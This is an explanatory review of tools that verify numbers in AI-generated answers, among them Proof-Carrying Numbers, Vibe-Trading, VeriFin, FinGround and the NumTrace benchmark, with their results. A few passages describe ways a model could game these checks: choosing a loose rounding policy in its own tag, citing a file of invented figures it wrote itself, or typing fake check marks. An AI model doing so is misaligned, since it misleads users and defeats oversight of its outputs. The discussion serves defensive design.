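*Monotonicity* means that if policy Π₁ is stricter than Π₂, every number that passes Π₁ also passes Π₂, so relaxing a policy can add marks but never remove them. This holds if "stricter" means that Π₁ accepts a subset of the numbers Π₂ accepts, but not if a developer just reduces the number of decimals. A displayed 5.5 matches a record of 5.49 at one decimal but fails at zero, so the seemingly looser policy removes a mark. To keep the guarantee, the developer has to keep the one-decimal rule and also accept numbers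 that pass the whole-number rule.

Solatorio also shows that a model cannot get the Verified label by writing a check mark or the word "verified" in its answer, because the display code ignores such text when it assigns labels. A check mark typed after an untagged number might still fool a reader. The paper's sample code removes imitation marks only from inside tags, so an interface needs to remove them elsewhere too.

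### A correct number in the wrong sentence

Suppose the model writes that Vietnam's economy grew by 5.7% in 2024, but tags the number with the record for the Philippines. The tag is valid and the values match, so the number gets a check mark without violating any of the theorems. The matching rules compare values but never compare the record's entity, indicator or time with the sentence. NumTrace, a study of correct figures attached to the wrong thing, measures how often such errors occur.

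The check can also miss a wrong unit. In the paper's sample prompt, the tag encloses the Philippine GDP figure but not the "USD" after it. If the model wrote "pesos" instead, the tagged text would be identical and the number would still pass.

The paper's screenshot shows a milder case. The model writes that growth in 2024 "is projected to be" 5.69%, but the retrieved record doesn't label the figure a projection. With rounding to two decimals, the number would have received a check mark, and a reader might have thought the mark covered the whole sentence.

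The World Bank has released PCN as open-source code. Pkg Stats' *@pcn-js/ui*, a copy of the instructions for the display component, lists the component's inputs as the record's identifier, the policy and the displayed text. The component does not receive the rest of the sentence, so it would mark the Vietnamese claim as verified. A reader who hovers over the mark sees the country, date, source value and display rule, and could notice that the country is wrong. The reader does not see the indicator, though, and if the model put a Philippine inflation rate in a sentence about Philippine growth, the country and year would both look right.

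It is unclear from the instructions whether the code accepts a displayed 6.4 when the recorded value is 5.7. The Pkg Stats page for the core package, *@pcn-js/core*, names the comparison function, compareByPolicy, but does not give its rounding formula. A developer can test this by registering a record with the value 5.7, setting the policy to zero decimals and displaying 6.4.

In the World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers*, Solatorio explains that the policy must arrive with the data. But the display component also accepts a policy from the model's own tag, and the example in the component's instructions uses that tag to set rounding to two decimals. A model could therefore write a wrong number and choose a policy loose enough to accept it. It would be safer to take the policy only from the data provider or the developer.

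Code could catch some wrong countries by comparing the record's entity with the country names in the sentence. If the sentence mentions Vietnam and the record is for the Philippines, the number would lose its mark. This wouldn't work for a sentence that begins "Its economy grew", or for one that compares the two countries and swaps their figures. In these cases, someone would first have to establish which country each number refers to.

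### In the World Bank's chatbot

PCN is part of Data360 Chat, a chatbot for the World Bank's development data. *Data360 Chat*, a May 2026 architecture document from the Bank, describes staff using the chatbot to look up indicators, retrieve time series and make charts. The display code runs in the chat interface, and a separate server supplies the data.

The World Bank's user guide, *Data analysis (Data360)*, describes two badges. "Verified" means the user can trace the value to a tool result, such as a data call that returned the same number. "Unverified" means the model gave a number without a matching result, so it covers both a figure that contradicts its record and one that has no record. The guide also warns that the badges do not replace the user's judgement, and advises asking about definitions when a number is a rate of change or another derived measure.

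The World Bank has not published how often the model tags its numbers. Solatorio's paper reports only that early experiments with prompting or light fine-tuning achieved "reasonable recall", and the chatbot's user guide gives no rate. Current models follow formatting instructions well, so the rate may be high. But even if a model tagged 95% of its numbers, independently of one another, about 40% of answers with ten numbers would have at least one that was never checked. Readers who often see correct numbers without marks may stop treating a missing mark as a warning.

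Researchers could easily measure a tagging rate by counting the numbers in a sample of answers, including only numbers that came from retrieved data, and then counting how many had a tag. They could also count how many of those tags pointed to the right record, which would catch the Vietnamese case that the display code cannot.

PCN does not yet check calculations. Solatorio leaves ratios and totals to future work, and suggests recomputing them from the underlying records. The data server can avoid part of the problem by doing the calculation itself. According to the World Bank's *Data360 MCP*, the server has tools that summarize a series and rank or compare countries. If such a tool returned an average with an identifier, the model would only have to copy it, and PCN could check the copy. The user would still have to trust the server to average the right values.

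### Derived values in Vibe-Trading

*Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) applies a similar check to AI agents that do financial research, and extends it to derived values. The agents run backtests, each a separate simulation, with its own results, of how a trading strategy would have performed on past data. When the model drafts an answer, it also declares the source of each number, and the software checks these declarations before releasing the answer.

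For a copied number, the software checks only the tool call, field or run named in the declaration. For a derived number, the model must declare an expression. The software checks that the expression gives the reported result and that every data value in it comes from accepted evidence. VeriFin uses a solver to do a related job for company filings.

Suppose one strategy has a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 1.2 and another has 0.9. The model writes that the first ratio is 33% higher and gives the expression (1.2 − 0.9) / 0.9. The number passes because both inputs are in the evidence and the arithmetic is right. But "25% higher" with the expression (1.2 − 0.9) / 1.2 would pass for the same reasons, even though it is wrong. The expression therefore also has to be checked against the wording of the claim.

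The software also accepts only results from approved tools and the backtesting engine as evidence. It does not accept a file as the engine's output if the model wrote or edited it. Otherwise, the model could save an invented Sharpe ratio to a file, cite the file and pass the check. The ban applies even if the file's contents match a genuine one, because the rule depends on what produced the file. PCN likewise needs to prevent the model from writing to its store of records, or its check would mean little.

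Wu and colleagues tested the evidence rules on 24 prepared claims about two backtests. Eight were correct, eight had the other run's value, and eight had a value found in neither run.

| Check | Correct claims accepted | Wrong-run claims accepted | Invented claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full check | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Value lookup without run identity | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

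In a third version, which excluded the engine's files from the evidence, the check rejected all eight correct claims. The test is small and its errors are clear-cut, but it shows why a checker should not search all the evidence for a matching number. Every claim in the test was a copied value, so it gives no error rate for derived values.

The full system was also tested with a real model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in four trials that involved pricing options or estimating the risk of loss. The model calculated and saved the correct values every time, but the system released only one answer in full. It removed unsupported figures from two others, and in the fourth trial it did not confirm results that the model had saved correctly. Strict checking can therefore withhold correct information from the user, though four trials are too few to estimate how often.

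The check missed an error in both option-pricing reports. They gave theta, the rate at which an option's value changes as time passes, as an annual figure when the tool had calculated it per day. For the call option in these trials, the standard formula gives a loss of about 6.41 per year, or 0.018 per calendar day. A reader would think the option, priced at 10.45, lost almost nothing in a year. Wu and colleagues propose attaching a machine-readable unit and time basis to each result and comparing them with the report's wording.

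## VeriFin: recomputing a derived figure from company filings

Vibe-Trading recalculates a derived number from an expression that the model supplies, so an answer that uses the wrong expression can still pass. VeriFin, which Hall and colleagues built for questions about US company accounts, takes the expression from a source that the answer cannot influence. Often that source is the company itself, since companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) attach machine-readable tags to their figures and declare which figures add up to which totals.

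### Tagged figures and declared sums

The tags use XBRL, the eXtensible Business Reporting Language. The SEC has required XBRL for financial statements since 2009, according to its *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2025). The SEC's *Inline XBRL* page describes the current version, in which the tags are embedded in the ordinary report, so people and programs read the same document.

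In XBRL, a tagged figure is called a fact. For example, Apple's *2025 Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report, gives research and development spending of $34,550 million for the year ended 27 September 2025. A fact records the figure's value, the period it covers, its unit and the place to which the company rounded it. It also names a concept from a standard list, such as research and development expense. If no standard concept fits, the company can create one.

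Companies declare sums separately. XBRL International, the organisation behind the standard, gives the example that gross profit equals revenue minus cost of sales. Each part xᵢ of a declared sum has a weight wᵢ of +1 or −1, and the total is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An SEC rule requires companies to declare a sum wherever a statement shows line items together with their total (quoted in XBRL US, 2012). These sums only connect different concepts within one period, so they cannot express growth from one year to the next or the total of one concept, such as sales, across regions.

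### Checking Apple's operating expenses

Hall and colleagues give the example of a question about Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal year 2025. The total is hidden from the evidence, but the two line items that add up to it remain.

1. *Retrieve.* Software searches Apple's filing, and no other company's, for relevant passages and table rows.
2. *Answer.* A language model reads them and answers, say, $62,151 million. The remaining steps treat this number as untrusted.
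3. *Plan.* A language model reads the question and the evidence, and proposes a metric, inputs, a period, a unit and a formula.
4. *Ground.* For each input, code looks for a filed fact with the right concept, period and unit. It takes the value from that fact, even if the planning model copied a different number.
5. *Authorise.* Code looks for a source for the formula other than the answer. Here it is the declared sum, in which both line items have a weight of +1.
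6. *Compare.* Code adds research and development to selling, general and administrative expenses, which gives 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151. The answer may differ from this by at most half a million dollars, because Apple reports in whole millions.

The answer passes, and VeriFin returns "verified". If the model had answered 57,467, the total for 2024, the answer would have been off by 4,684 and VeriFin would have returned "violated". If the code cannot find a fact for an input or a source for the formula, VeriFin abstains.

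The last step uses Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of statements about numbers can all be true at once. For Apple, it receives the two filed values, the formula and the requirement that the answer be within the tolerance. Since the inputs are all fixed, ordinary code could do the same job with an addition and a comparison. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later checker that does this for the same set of questions.

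A solver can also list the statements that conflict, which can help explain a rejection but does not always narrow the search for the error. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model gave Texas Instruments' current assets as $8,946 million, when the filed parts add up to $13,750 million. Z3 listed all seven statements it had received as the conflict. Subtracting one total from the other is more helpful here, because the difference of $4,804 million is exactly the company's inventory, which the model had left out.

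Hall and colleagues also sent the solver's diagnosis back to the models that had answered wrongly. On XBRLFiling, their own set of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 40.5% of its rejected answers at the first attempt when given the diagnosis, compared with 23.1% after a generic request to try again. They scored the two conditions on separate sets of answers, so the gap only suggests that the diagnosis helps. The diagnosis can also include the filed values and the formula, which leaves the model little to do except add the values.

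### Choosing the facts and the formula

Most of VeriFin's difficulty is in steps 3 to 5. To find the concept for an input, the code first checks whether a declared sum specifies it, then looks in a registry that maps 126 common financial terms to XBRL concepts. If both fail, it looks for concepts whose names contain every word of the row's label and picks the one with the fewest extra words. "Accounts payable" would match AccountsPayableCurrent, where the only extra word is "Current".

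A close match can still be the wrong XBRL concept. For example, ProfitLoss includes profit that belongs to outside shareholders of a company's subsidiaries, while NetIncomeLoss leaves it out. Hall and colleagues explain that VeriFin does not catch this kind of mismatch when it grounds the inputs. The mismatch appears later as a violation, so a correct answer may be rejected.

To find the formula, VeriFin looks first for an operation stated in the question, then for a declared sum, then for a definition in its 59-entry registry of financial metrics, and finally for a definition in the text of the filing. It abstains if none of these gives a complete and unambiguous formula.

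The source of the formula matters because the same ratio can be calculated in more than one way. Analysts measure how efficiently a company uses its property and equipment by dividing sales by the value of those assets. Apple's sales were $416,161 million, and the assets were worth $49,834 million at the end of the year and $45,680 million a year earlier. Dividing by the year-end value gives 8.35, while dividing by the average of the two values gives 8.71. The arithmetic is right in both cases. One of Guan and colleagues' example questions specifies the average, so that formula applies. If a question gives only the name of the ratio, the registry's definition applies, and an answer that follows the other convention fails.

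### Rounding in sums

VeriFin's tolerance allows for rounding in the total but not in the parts. Suppose a company spends $10.4 million each on marketing and research, or $20.8 million in all. Rounded to whole millions, its accounts show 10, 10 and 21. VeriFin would add the rounded parts, get 20, and reject the company's reported total of 21.

Accountants' software had the same problem under the original XBRL rules, raising false warnings whenever rounded figures did not add up. XBRL International's *Calculations 1.1* (2022) replaces each rounded figure with the range of values it could stand for. In the example, each 10 stands for anything from 9.5 to 10.5, so the sum lies between 19 and 21. The reported total of 21 stands for anything from 20.5 to 21.5. The ranges overlap, so the figures are consistent.

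However, the range widens with every line item. In a sum of 20 items, each rounded to the nearest million, a total wrong by $10 million would pass.

Ranges also handle answers that are less precise than the filing. For Apple's operating expenses, "$62.2 billion" is correctly rounded, and as a range it covers $62,150 million to $62,250 million, which includes the true total. But Hall and colleagues base the tolerance on the filing's precision, not the answer's, so their rule would reject "$62.2 billion" for being $49 million too high.

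### Results with six answer models

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin in 18 settings, using answers from six language models to three sets of questions. One set, XBRLFiling, has 600 questions about 15 financial metrics, drawn from the annual reports of 28 US companies. The other two come from existing benchmarks, with 67 numerical questions from FinanceBench and 403 from TAT-DQA, which covers the tables and text of financial reports.

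For four of the answer models, VeriFin also ran three other checkers on the same answers. The simplest was a language model that read the question, the retrieved evidence and the answer, then judged whether to accept the answer.

The second came from *FinDVer* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for which financial experts wrote and labelled 2,400 claims about company filings. The method retrieves the ten most relevant paragraphs or tables and asks a model to reason step by step before deciding whether the filing supports the claim. Hall and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5.

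Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025) designed the third, VerifierFC, for fact-checking numerical claims in general (*Think Right, Not More*). They had noticed that models sometimes abandon a correct verdict as they continue reasoning. One model, for example, treated 400 billion Kenyan shillings and 3,718 million US dollars as conflicting figures, although the amounts were roughly equal. VerifierFC therefore generates ten lines of reasoning, and a small trained model picks the most promising one.

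VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of the 18 settings. Its clearest advantage was on Qwen3-30B's answers to XBRLFiling, where it accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones, while the model judge accepted 166 correct and 87 wrong. FinDVer's method accepted 34 wrong answers, and VerifierFC accepted 27, though it decided fewer than a third of the cases. The comparison somewhat favours VeriFin, because it could read the filed facts while the other checkers worked from retrieved text.

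The table shows how VeriFin handled correct answers. Coverage is the share of questions on which it reached a verdict, and precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct.

| Answer model | Questions | Correct answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Coverage | Precision, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | XBRLFiling | 35 | 73 | 98.3% | 90.0–100% |
| Qwen3-30B | XBRLFiling | 304 | 63 | 99.7% | 98.8–100% |
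| Claude Haiku 4.5 | XBRLFiling | 455 | 46 | 98.8% | 99.2–100% |
| GPT-5.5 | XBRLFiling | 560 | 37 | 100% | 99.3–100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FinanceBench | 10 | 7 | 49.3% | 69.2–100% |
| GPT-5.5 | FinanceBench | 34 | 6 | 70.1% | 89.7–100% |
| GPT-5.5 | TAT-DQA | 282 | 28 | 80.1% | 98.7–100% |

The first row is odd. VeriFin verified GPT-5.5's correct answers to 560 of the 600 questions. If it built the same check for a question every time, it could reject another model's correct answers only on the other 40, yet it rejected 73 from Qwen2.5-7B. Either the planning step produced different checks in different runs, or the scoring counted some answers as correct that fall outside VeriFin's strict tolerance. Hall and colleagues mention disagreements over tolerance but do not count them.

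The intervals depend on how many answers VeriFin accepted. With n accepted answers and no errors, the lower end is 0.025 to the power 1/n, which is 69.2% for 10 answers and 99.3% for 560. This assumes that errors are independent, but errors on questions about the same few companies and metrics may well be correlated, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Precision is also a poor measure of a checker when nearly all the answers are right. GPT-5.5 answered only three XBRLFiling questions wrongly, so a checker that accepted everything would have had a precision of 99.5%. A better measure is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. The same calculation gives an upper limit on that share of 1.6% for Qwen3-30B, where VeriFin rejected 231 wrong answers, but 71% for GPT-5.5, where it rejected three.

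### A smaller advantage with a stronger model

On GPT-5.5's answers to XBRLFiling, FinDVer's method and VerifierFC also accepted no wrong answers, but FinDVer's method did so by rejecting about 230 correct answers, and VerifierFC by abstaining on more than half of the questions. The model judge accepted one wrong answer, and the difference in precision between it and VeriFin was not statistically significant.

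On the other two sets, VeriFin did prevent errors, but it also accepted fewer correct answers than the judge, which approved nearly everything. The published rates imply that on FinanceBench the judge accepted 57 correct answers and nine wrong ones, while VeriFin accepted 34 correct answers and no wrong ones. On TAT-DQA the judge accepted about 370 correct answers and 31 wrong ones, compared with VeriFin's 282 and none. Whether VeriFin's result is better depends on what a wrong figure costs compared with paying a person to check a correct one. In a published valuation, one wrong figure may cost far more than an hour of checking.

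VeriFin's rejections are also less reliable when the answer model is stronger. On XBRLFiling, about two-thirds of the Claude Haiku 4.5 answers it rejected were wrong, but of the 40 GPT-5.5 answers it rejected, 37 were correct. Models released since then make even fewer mistakes, so when VeriFin marks one of their answers "violated", a person should check the filing before anything is corrected.

### Easy formulas and misread questions

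XBRLFiling suits VeriFin unusually well because Hall and colleagues built its questions from companies' declared sums, which VeriFin also uses to find its formulas. VeriFin reached a verdict on at least 97% of these questions for every answer model, but on only 49% to 82% of the questions in the other two sets.

The benchmark also treats a figure that a company has already published as a derived one. Apple's report gives total operating expenses of $62,151 million, so in ordinary use a lookup would be enough. Recomputation is more useful for growth rates and ratios, which companies often don't report and declared sums rarely cover.

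For those, VeriFin often has to rely on its registry, where 19 of the 59 metric entries are specific to FinanceBench. Its FinanceBench results therefore probably overstate how well it would handle unfamiliar metrics. Even with these entries, it abstained on at least 18% of the FinanceBench questions for every answer model.

FinVerify is a partial replication. Guan and colleagues reused Claude Haiku 4.5's answers from Hall and colleagues but retrieved the filings themselves and did not use VeriFin's formulas.

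| Questions | Checker | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Correct rejected | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | VeriFin | 455 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| XBRLFiling | FinVerify | 484 | 1 | 17 | 4 |
| FinanceBench | VeriFin | 28 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| FinanceBench | FinVerify | 29 | 4 | 6 | 17 |

On XBRLFiling, a separately built checker achieved almost the same precision with fewer false rejects, which suggests that performance depends mostly on the filed facts and declared sums. The four errors on FinanceBench are debatable. In one, the model answered 20.0 and the reference answer was "approximately $20 billion". If such answers are correct, FinVerify performed better than its score indicates, and VeriFin should have accepted them.

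VeriFin's most serious weakness is in the planning step, because if it sets up the wrong problem, the resulting check looks no different from a correct one. In one case, it rejected a correct answer for fiscal 2025 because it compared the answer with facts for 2026. In another, it mistook the net value of a company's property and equipment for the gross value, so it adjusted for depreciation that had already been deducted.

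These misreadings caused false rejects, but they could also cause false accepts if the answering model and the planning model misread a question the same way. Suppose a user wants Apple's operating expenses for the calendar year 2025. Both models might take this to mean the fiscal year, which ended in September, and VeriFin would then verify the fiscal-year figure of $62,151 million. XBRLFiling is unlikely to reveal this problem if its questions name the fiscal year, as its Apple question does. Unlike Proof-Carrying Numbers, VeriFin checks the period and concept, but only as the planning model understood them, so it can still accept a correct figure attached to the wrong thing, which is the error NumTrace measures.

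Missing minus signs are another source of false rejects. Apple reported other income of −$321 million for 2025, but Hall and colleagues' table for the example omits the minus sign. Apple's operating income was $133,050 million, so its income before taxes was $132,729 million. A checker that added 321 instead of subtracting it would get $133,371 million and reject the correct answer.

The filed data can be wrong too. SEC staff have written to individual companies about their tagging, and in 2012 XBRL US warned that many filings had incomplete declared sums. Filings may have improved since then, but VeriFin cannot independently detect a missing part. If Texas Instruments had left inventory out of its declared sum, VeriFin would have verified the wrong total of 8,946 and rejected the right one.

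### FinGround: recomputing from ordinary tables

Many documents have no XBRL tags. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that instead recomputes figures from the tables in financial reports. The system splits an answer into atomic claims and sorts them into six types, including computational. For a computational claim such as "gross margin was 62.4%", it picks the implied formula from 47 templates, finds the inputs in table cells and recalculates the result.

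FinGround covers more documents than VeriFin and checks whole answers rather than single numbers. But it takes the formula from the wording of the claim, so if the claim uses the wrong definition, it may check the claim against that same definition. It also needs to find the right cells. In a four-week trial with 24 financial analysts, it missed 27 errors, and more than half were in computational claims whose inputs were outside the passages it had retrieved.

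FinGround also has a much looser tolerance than VeriFin. It accepts a recomputed value within 0.5% of the claim. For Apple's operating expenses, that is about $311 million either way, compared with $0.5 million for VeriFin. FinGround would accept "$62.2 billion", but also a wrong answer of $62,400 million.

FinGround's F1 score on computational claims was 90.2%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of errors caught. Small errors were harder to catch. In a test of 50 claims of various types whose wrong values were within 5% of the true ones, FinGround caught 71.4%. Guo and colleagues recommend that a person check every numerical claim when small errors could have serious consequences.

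## NumTrace: correct figures attached to the wrong thing

In October 2026, researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. The model answered 256, a number it had copied correctly from a filing. But 256 was the holding of one firm in the group, and the group as a whole held 2,854,645 shares.

An answer can copy a figure correctly from its source but attach it to the wrong thing. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) call this error "right number, wrong account" in *NumTrace*. A check that only looks for the number in the source would accept it, and Proof-Carrying Numbers could give it a check mark. Comparing the answer with the correct total would catch the error, but would not show whether the model had invented the number, miscopied it or taken it from the wrong row. The NumTrace benchmark distinguishes these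 errors by judging a number separately from what it refers to.

### Questions and agents

NumTrace has 540 questions about a frozen set of 2,163 documents, nearly all of them filings with the SEC. They fall into three groups:

- 120 questions concern the financial statements of 30 large US companies, such as their debt or earnings per share.
- 200 concern deferred compensation, which is pay that a company owes its executives at a later date. An answer has to match each balance to the right executive, plan and year.
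- 220 concern Form 13F, a quarterly report of shareholdings. Investment managers must file it if they control at least $100 million in the securities it covers, mainly shares traded on US exchanges.

In a financial statement, the label beside a number mostly explains what the number means. On Form 13F, the meaning also depends on the form's instructions, which are in a separate document.

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with the same procedure. Each model writes up to six search queries, and each query returns five passages. The model then quotes the lines it needs, chooses a unit and a formula for each figure, and writes a short report that cites a source for every number. The models had no other tools and answered each question once, so agents that can search longer may do better.

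### Value, binding and support

Fixed code extracts the numbers from each report and gives three verdicts on every number it can score.

The *value* check compares the figure's digits with those at the cited place, to the precision the model used. If the model calculated the figure, the inputs must match their sources and the formula must give the stated result. The check ignores minus signs and factors of a thousand.

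*Binding* concerns whether the number refers to what the claim says it does. Zhu and colleagues use the word for a number's referent, not for the link between a claim and its source span. They divide the referent into entity, concept, period, unit and scope. Scope distinguishes, for example, a single firm from its group.

*Support* covers whether the cited source is an authoritative filing that no later version has replaced, and whether it backs both the number and what the number refers to.

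The figure of 256 shares is correct in value but fails on binding, because it is attached to the wrong entity and scope. It also fails on support, because the cited row does not give the group's total. The table shows a real failure for each part of the referent.

| Wrong part | What the model reported | What the number was | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity and scope | GPT-6 Astra: the Point72 group held 256 Take-Two shares | One firm's holding | 2,854,645 shares |
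| Concept | Claude Opus 5.5: $4,892 million for ExxonMobil's debt due within a year | Only the long-term debt due within a year | $4,955 million |
| Period | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: $7,832 million for the current part of Microsoft's long-term debt at the end of fiscal 2026 | The figure in a first-quarter report | $9,227 million |
| Unit | Claude Opus 5.5: $0.54 million for an entry in JPMorgan's deferred pay table | A figure in dollars, read as thousands | $542 |

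These errors also occur outside finance. *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (2026) describes the same difficulty in medical and scientific reviews, where a model has to match each number to the right variable, unit and experimental condition. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) reports that Mistral Small 4, in a test of unit conversion, labelled a figure in centimetres as metres.

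The ExxonMobil error is less clear-cut than the others. GPT-6 Astra also gave the smaller figure, but its report correctly called it long-term debt due within one year, which the filing supports. The answer failed because the question asked for all debt due within a year, which includes another $63 million of bank loans, and NumTrace can take the concept from the question instead of the model's wording. "Right number, wrong account" therefore covers some accurate statements that answer a different question. A checker given only the claim and its source would correctly accept them.

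### The error rate

Let Vᵢ be 1 if claim i passes the value check and 0 if it fails, and let Bᵢ be the same for binding. For n scored claims, the rate of right numbers in the wrong account is

(1/n) × [V₁(1 − B₁) + V₂(1 − B₂) + … + Vₙ(1 − Bₙ)]

Each term is 1 only when the value passes and the binding fails. The rate is therefore how much the pass rate drops when a binding check is added to the value check.

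Subtracting the binding pass rate from the value pass rate does not give the share of claims that attach a correct figure to the wrong thing, because other claims can have the right referent and the wrong digits. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two invented sets of 100 claims. In the first, 80 claims pass both checks, 10 pass only value and 10 pass only binding. In the second, 90 pass both and 10 fail both. In both sets, 90% of claims pass the value check and 90% pass the binding check, but the share with a correct figure attached to the wrong thing is 10% in the first and zero in the second.

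| Share of scored claims | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value passes, all questions | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Binding passes, financial statements | 98.2% | 99.3% | 92.5% |
| Binding passes, deferred compensation | 99.0% | 99.7% | 93.7% |
| Binding passes, Form 13F | 81.8% | 82.7% | 65.4% |
| Binding passes, group totals on Form 13F | 48.5% | 41.9% | 43.0% |
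| Right number, wrong account, all questions | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Right number, wrong account, Form 13F | 18.2% | 17.3% | 34.3% |

The models rarely miscopied a number. On statements and deferred compensation, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also rarely mistook what a number meant. Form 13F caused most of the errors, although its rows are not hard to read. When a question asked about one firm's position, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed the binding check every time, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 87.8% of the time.

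### Why group totals fail

A group's holdings are often split across several reports. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026) explains that a manager can list some of its holdings on its own form while another manager reports the rest. Separate companies in a group can also file their own forms for the same quarter, as Point72 Hong Kong's *Form 13F-HR* (2023) and Point72 Middle East's *Form 13F-HR* (2023) show for the end of 2022.

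To calculate the Point72 total, a model has to find the Take-Two rows in each affiliated firm's report, decide which rows belong to the group, and then add the shares. Column 7 of the form helps with the second step because it gives a number for each other manager that shares control of the position, and a list elsewhere in the report matches those numbers to names.

When asked for a group's total holding, the models often stopped after one report. These questions make up 11% of the set but account for 172 of the 394 cases where a correct figure was attached to the wrong thing. In half of those 172, the model gave the holding of a single firm. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 reported that Prudential's group held 23,240,649 shares in the chipmaker Broadcom. The group held 28,526,203, and the lower figure was the holding of one member, Jennison Associates. A reader might question a total of 256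 shares for a large investment group, but a total that is 19% too low looks plausible.

Limited search is a likelier cause of these errors than the wording of the questions. The Point72 question, at least, explicitly includes affiliated managers that file part of the group's holdings. Zhu and colleagues retrieved all the necessary passages for only 57% of the questions they could test, using standard queries and the same limit of six searches. Still, a model that has found only one firm's report can include that limitation in its answer instead of presenting the figure as the total.

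The pass rates may even overstate the models' ability to add up a group's holdings. In 24 of the 60 group questions, no other firm's shares counted in that quarter, so a model that always gave the main filer's holding would answer 40% of the questions correctly. The models passed on 42% to 49% of their claims. Claims and questions are different units, but the similar percentages suggest that the models rarely added up a group correctly. The rates are also uncertain because the questions cover only nine groups. When Zhu and colleagues allowed for this, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate was 29% to 68%.

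A manager can correct a Form 13F report by filing either a restatement, which replaces the whole original, or an amendment that only adds missing holdings. Anyone who confuses the two will count shares twice or leave some out.

The other source of error is the unit, because managers reported values in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023 and have reported them in dollars since. According to the SEC, the filing date determines which form applies, even when the report covers an earlier quarter. An unchanged $5 million position could therefore appear as 5,000 in a report filed in November 2022 and as 5,000,000 in the next one. In questions about the change, 92.7% of Claude Opus 5.5's claims and 97.8% of GPT-6 Astra's passed the binding check.

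### When the scorer is wrong

The first version of NumTrace's scorer gave Claude Opus 5.5 a binding pass rate of 70.8%. Zhu and colleagues examined 224 of the failures and found that the scorer had caused 172 of them. For instance, it misread periods written in ordinary words and counted refusals as missing answers. After they fixed 18 kinds of error, the pass rate for the same answers rose to 93.8%. In a new sample of 78 failures, the scorer had caused two.

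They made these fixes using only Claude's answers and then ran the finished scorer on the other two models, so any remaining scorer errors specific to how those models write would count against those models. In one known flaw, the scorer assigns a bare year to the wrong fiscal year, which probably exaggerates DeepSeek's errors on deferred compensation.

Fixed code often rejects correct answers because of their format. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to train language models. One audit in the survey found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares a rule-based checker with a language model on 500 maths answers. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while the model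 wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. One answer that the rule-based checker wrongly rejected was 0.028672, which equals the reference answer, 448/15625.

Small formatting differences can largely determine a result. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct maths answers without changing their meaning and gave them to four rule-based checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For one checker, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, so a full stop after a correct answer could lead to its rejection. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, parsing scientific notation more leniently raised one model's score from 1.7% to 98.8%.

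Rules can also accept wrong answers, and they do so consistently. One of Xin's checkers allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. Among answers that were off by one, it rejected all those with a correct value below 10,000 and accepted all those it judged with a correct value of 10,000 or more. The average false-accept rate of 16% does not show this threshold.

### What the expert found

A financial analyst checked 360 of the models' claims against the filings. Half of these claims had passed all three of the final scorer's checks, and the rest had failed at least one.

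| Verdict | Scorer's passes that the analyst overturned | Scorer's failures that the analyst overturned | Estimated pass rate: scorer | Estimated pass rate: analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 of 329 | 26 of 31 | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| Binding | 21 of 225 | 25 of 135 | 90.6% | 88.0% |
| Support | 9 of 180 | 42 of 180 | 87.6% | 86.3% |

Most of the apparent copying errors were the scorer's mistakes, so the models copied numbers more reliably than the main results suggest. The scorer also made binding errors in both directions, which partly cancelled out. The overall binding rate is therefore more trustworthy than the scorer's label for any one claim.

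Group totals are an exception, because the scorer's errors on them mostly favoured the models. The analyst rejected 11 of the 14 group claims whose binding the scorer had marked correct, and accepted only one of the 59 it had marked wrong.

The review also reverses the order of the two leading models. The scorer's estimated binding pass rates for this sample were 94.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 94.0% for Claude Opus 5.5, while the analyst's were 89.7% and 94.4%. The uncertainty is too large for either ranking to be reliable. The analyst had also seen labels from a GPT-based and a Claude-based language model, which may have influenced some judgements.

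### Who decides what a number means

Zhu and colleagues used 216 written rules to generate the correct answers that the scorer compares against. Only 22 of these rules follow an outside authority, such as the instructions for Form 13F. The other 194 are their own conventions, and other reasonable conventions would change some of the answers. For example, in nine of the 12 questions on long-term debt, they count the part due within a year as long-term. A model that left this part out could fail on concept, even though the standard XBRL definition does not settle whether to include it.

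NumTrace follows the SEC's rule on units, but this can still attach the wrong unit to a figure. For 13 quarterly reports, share prices imply a different unit from the one the rule requires, probably because the manager used the wrong one. If a question used one of those reports, a model that noticed the discrepancy and corrected the value would fail.

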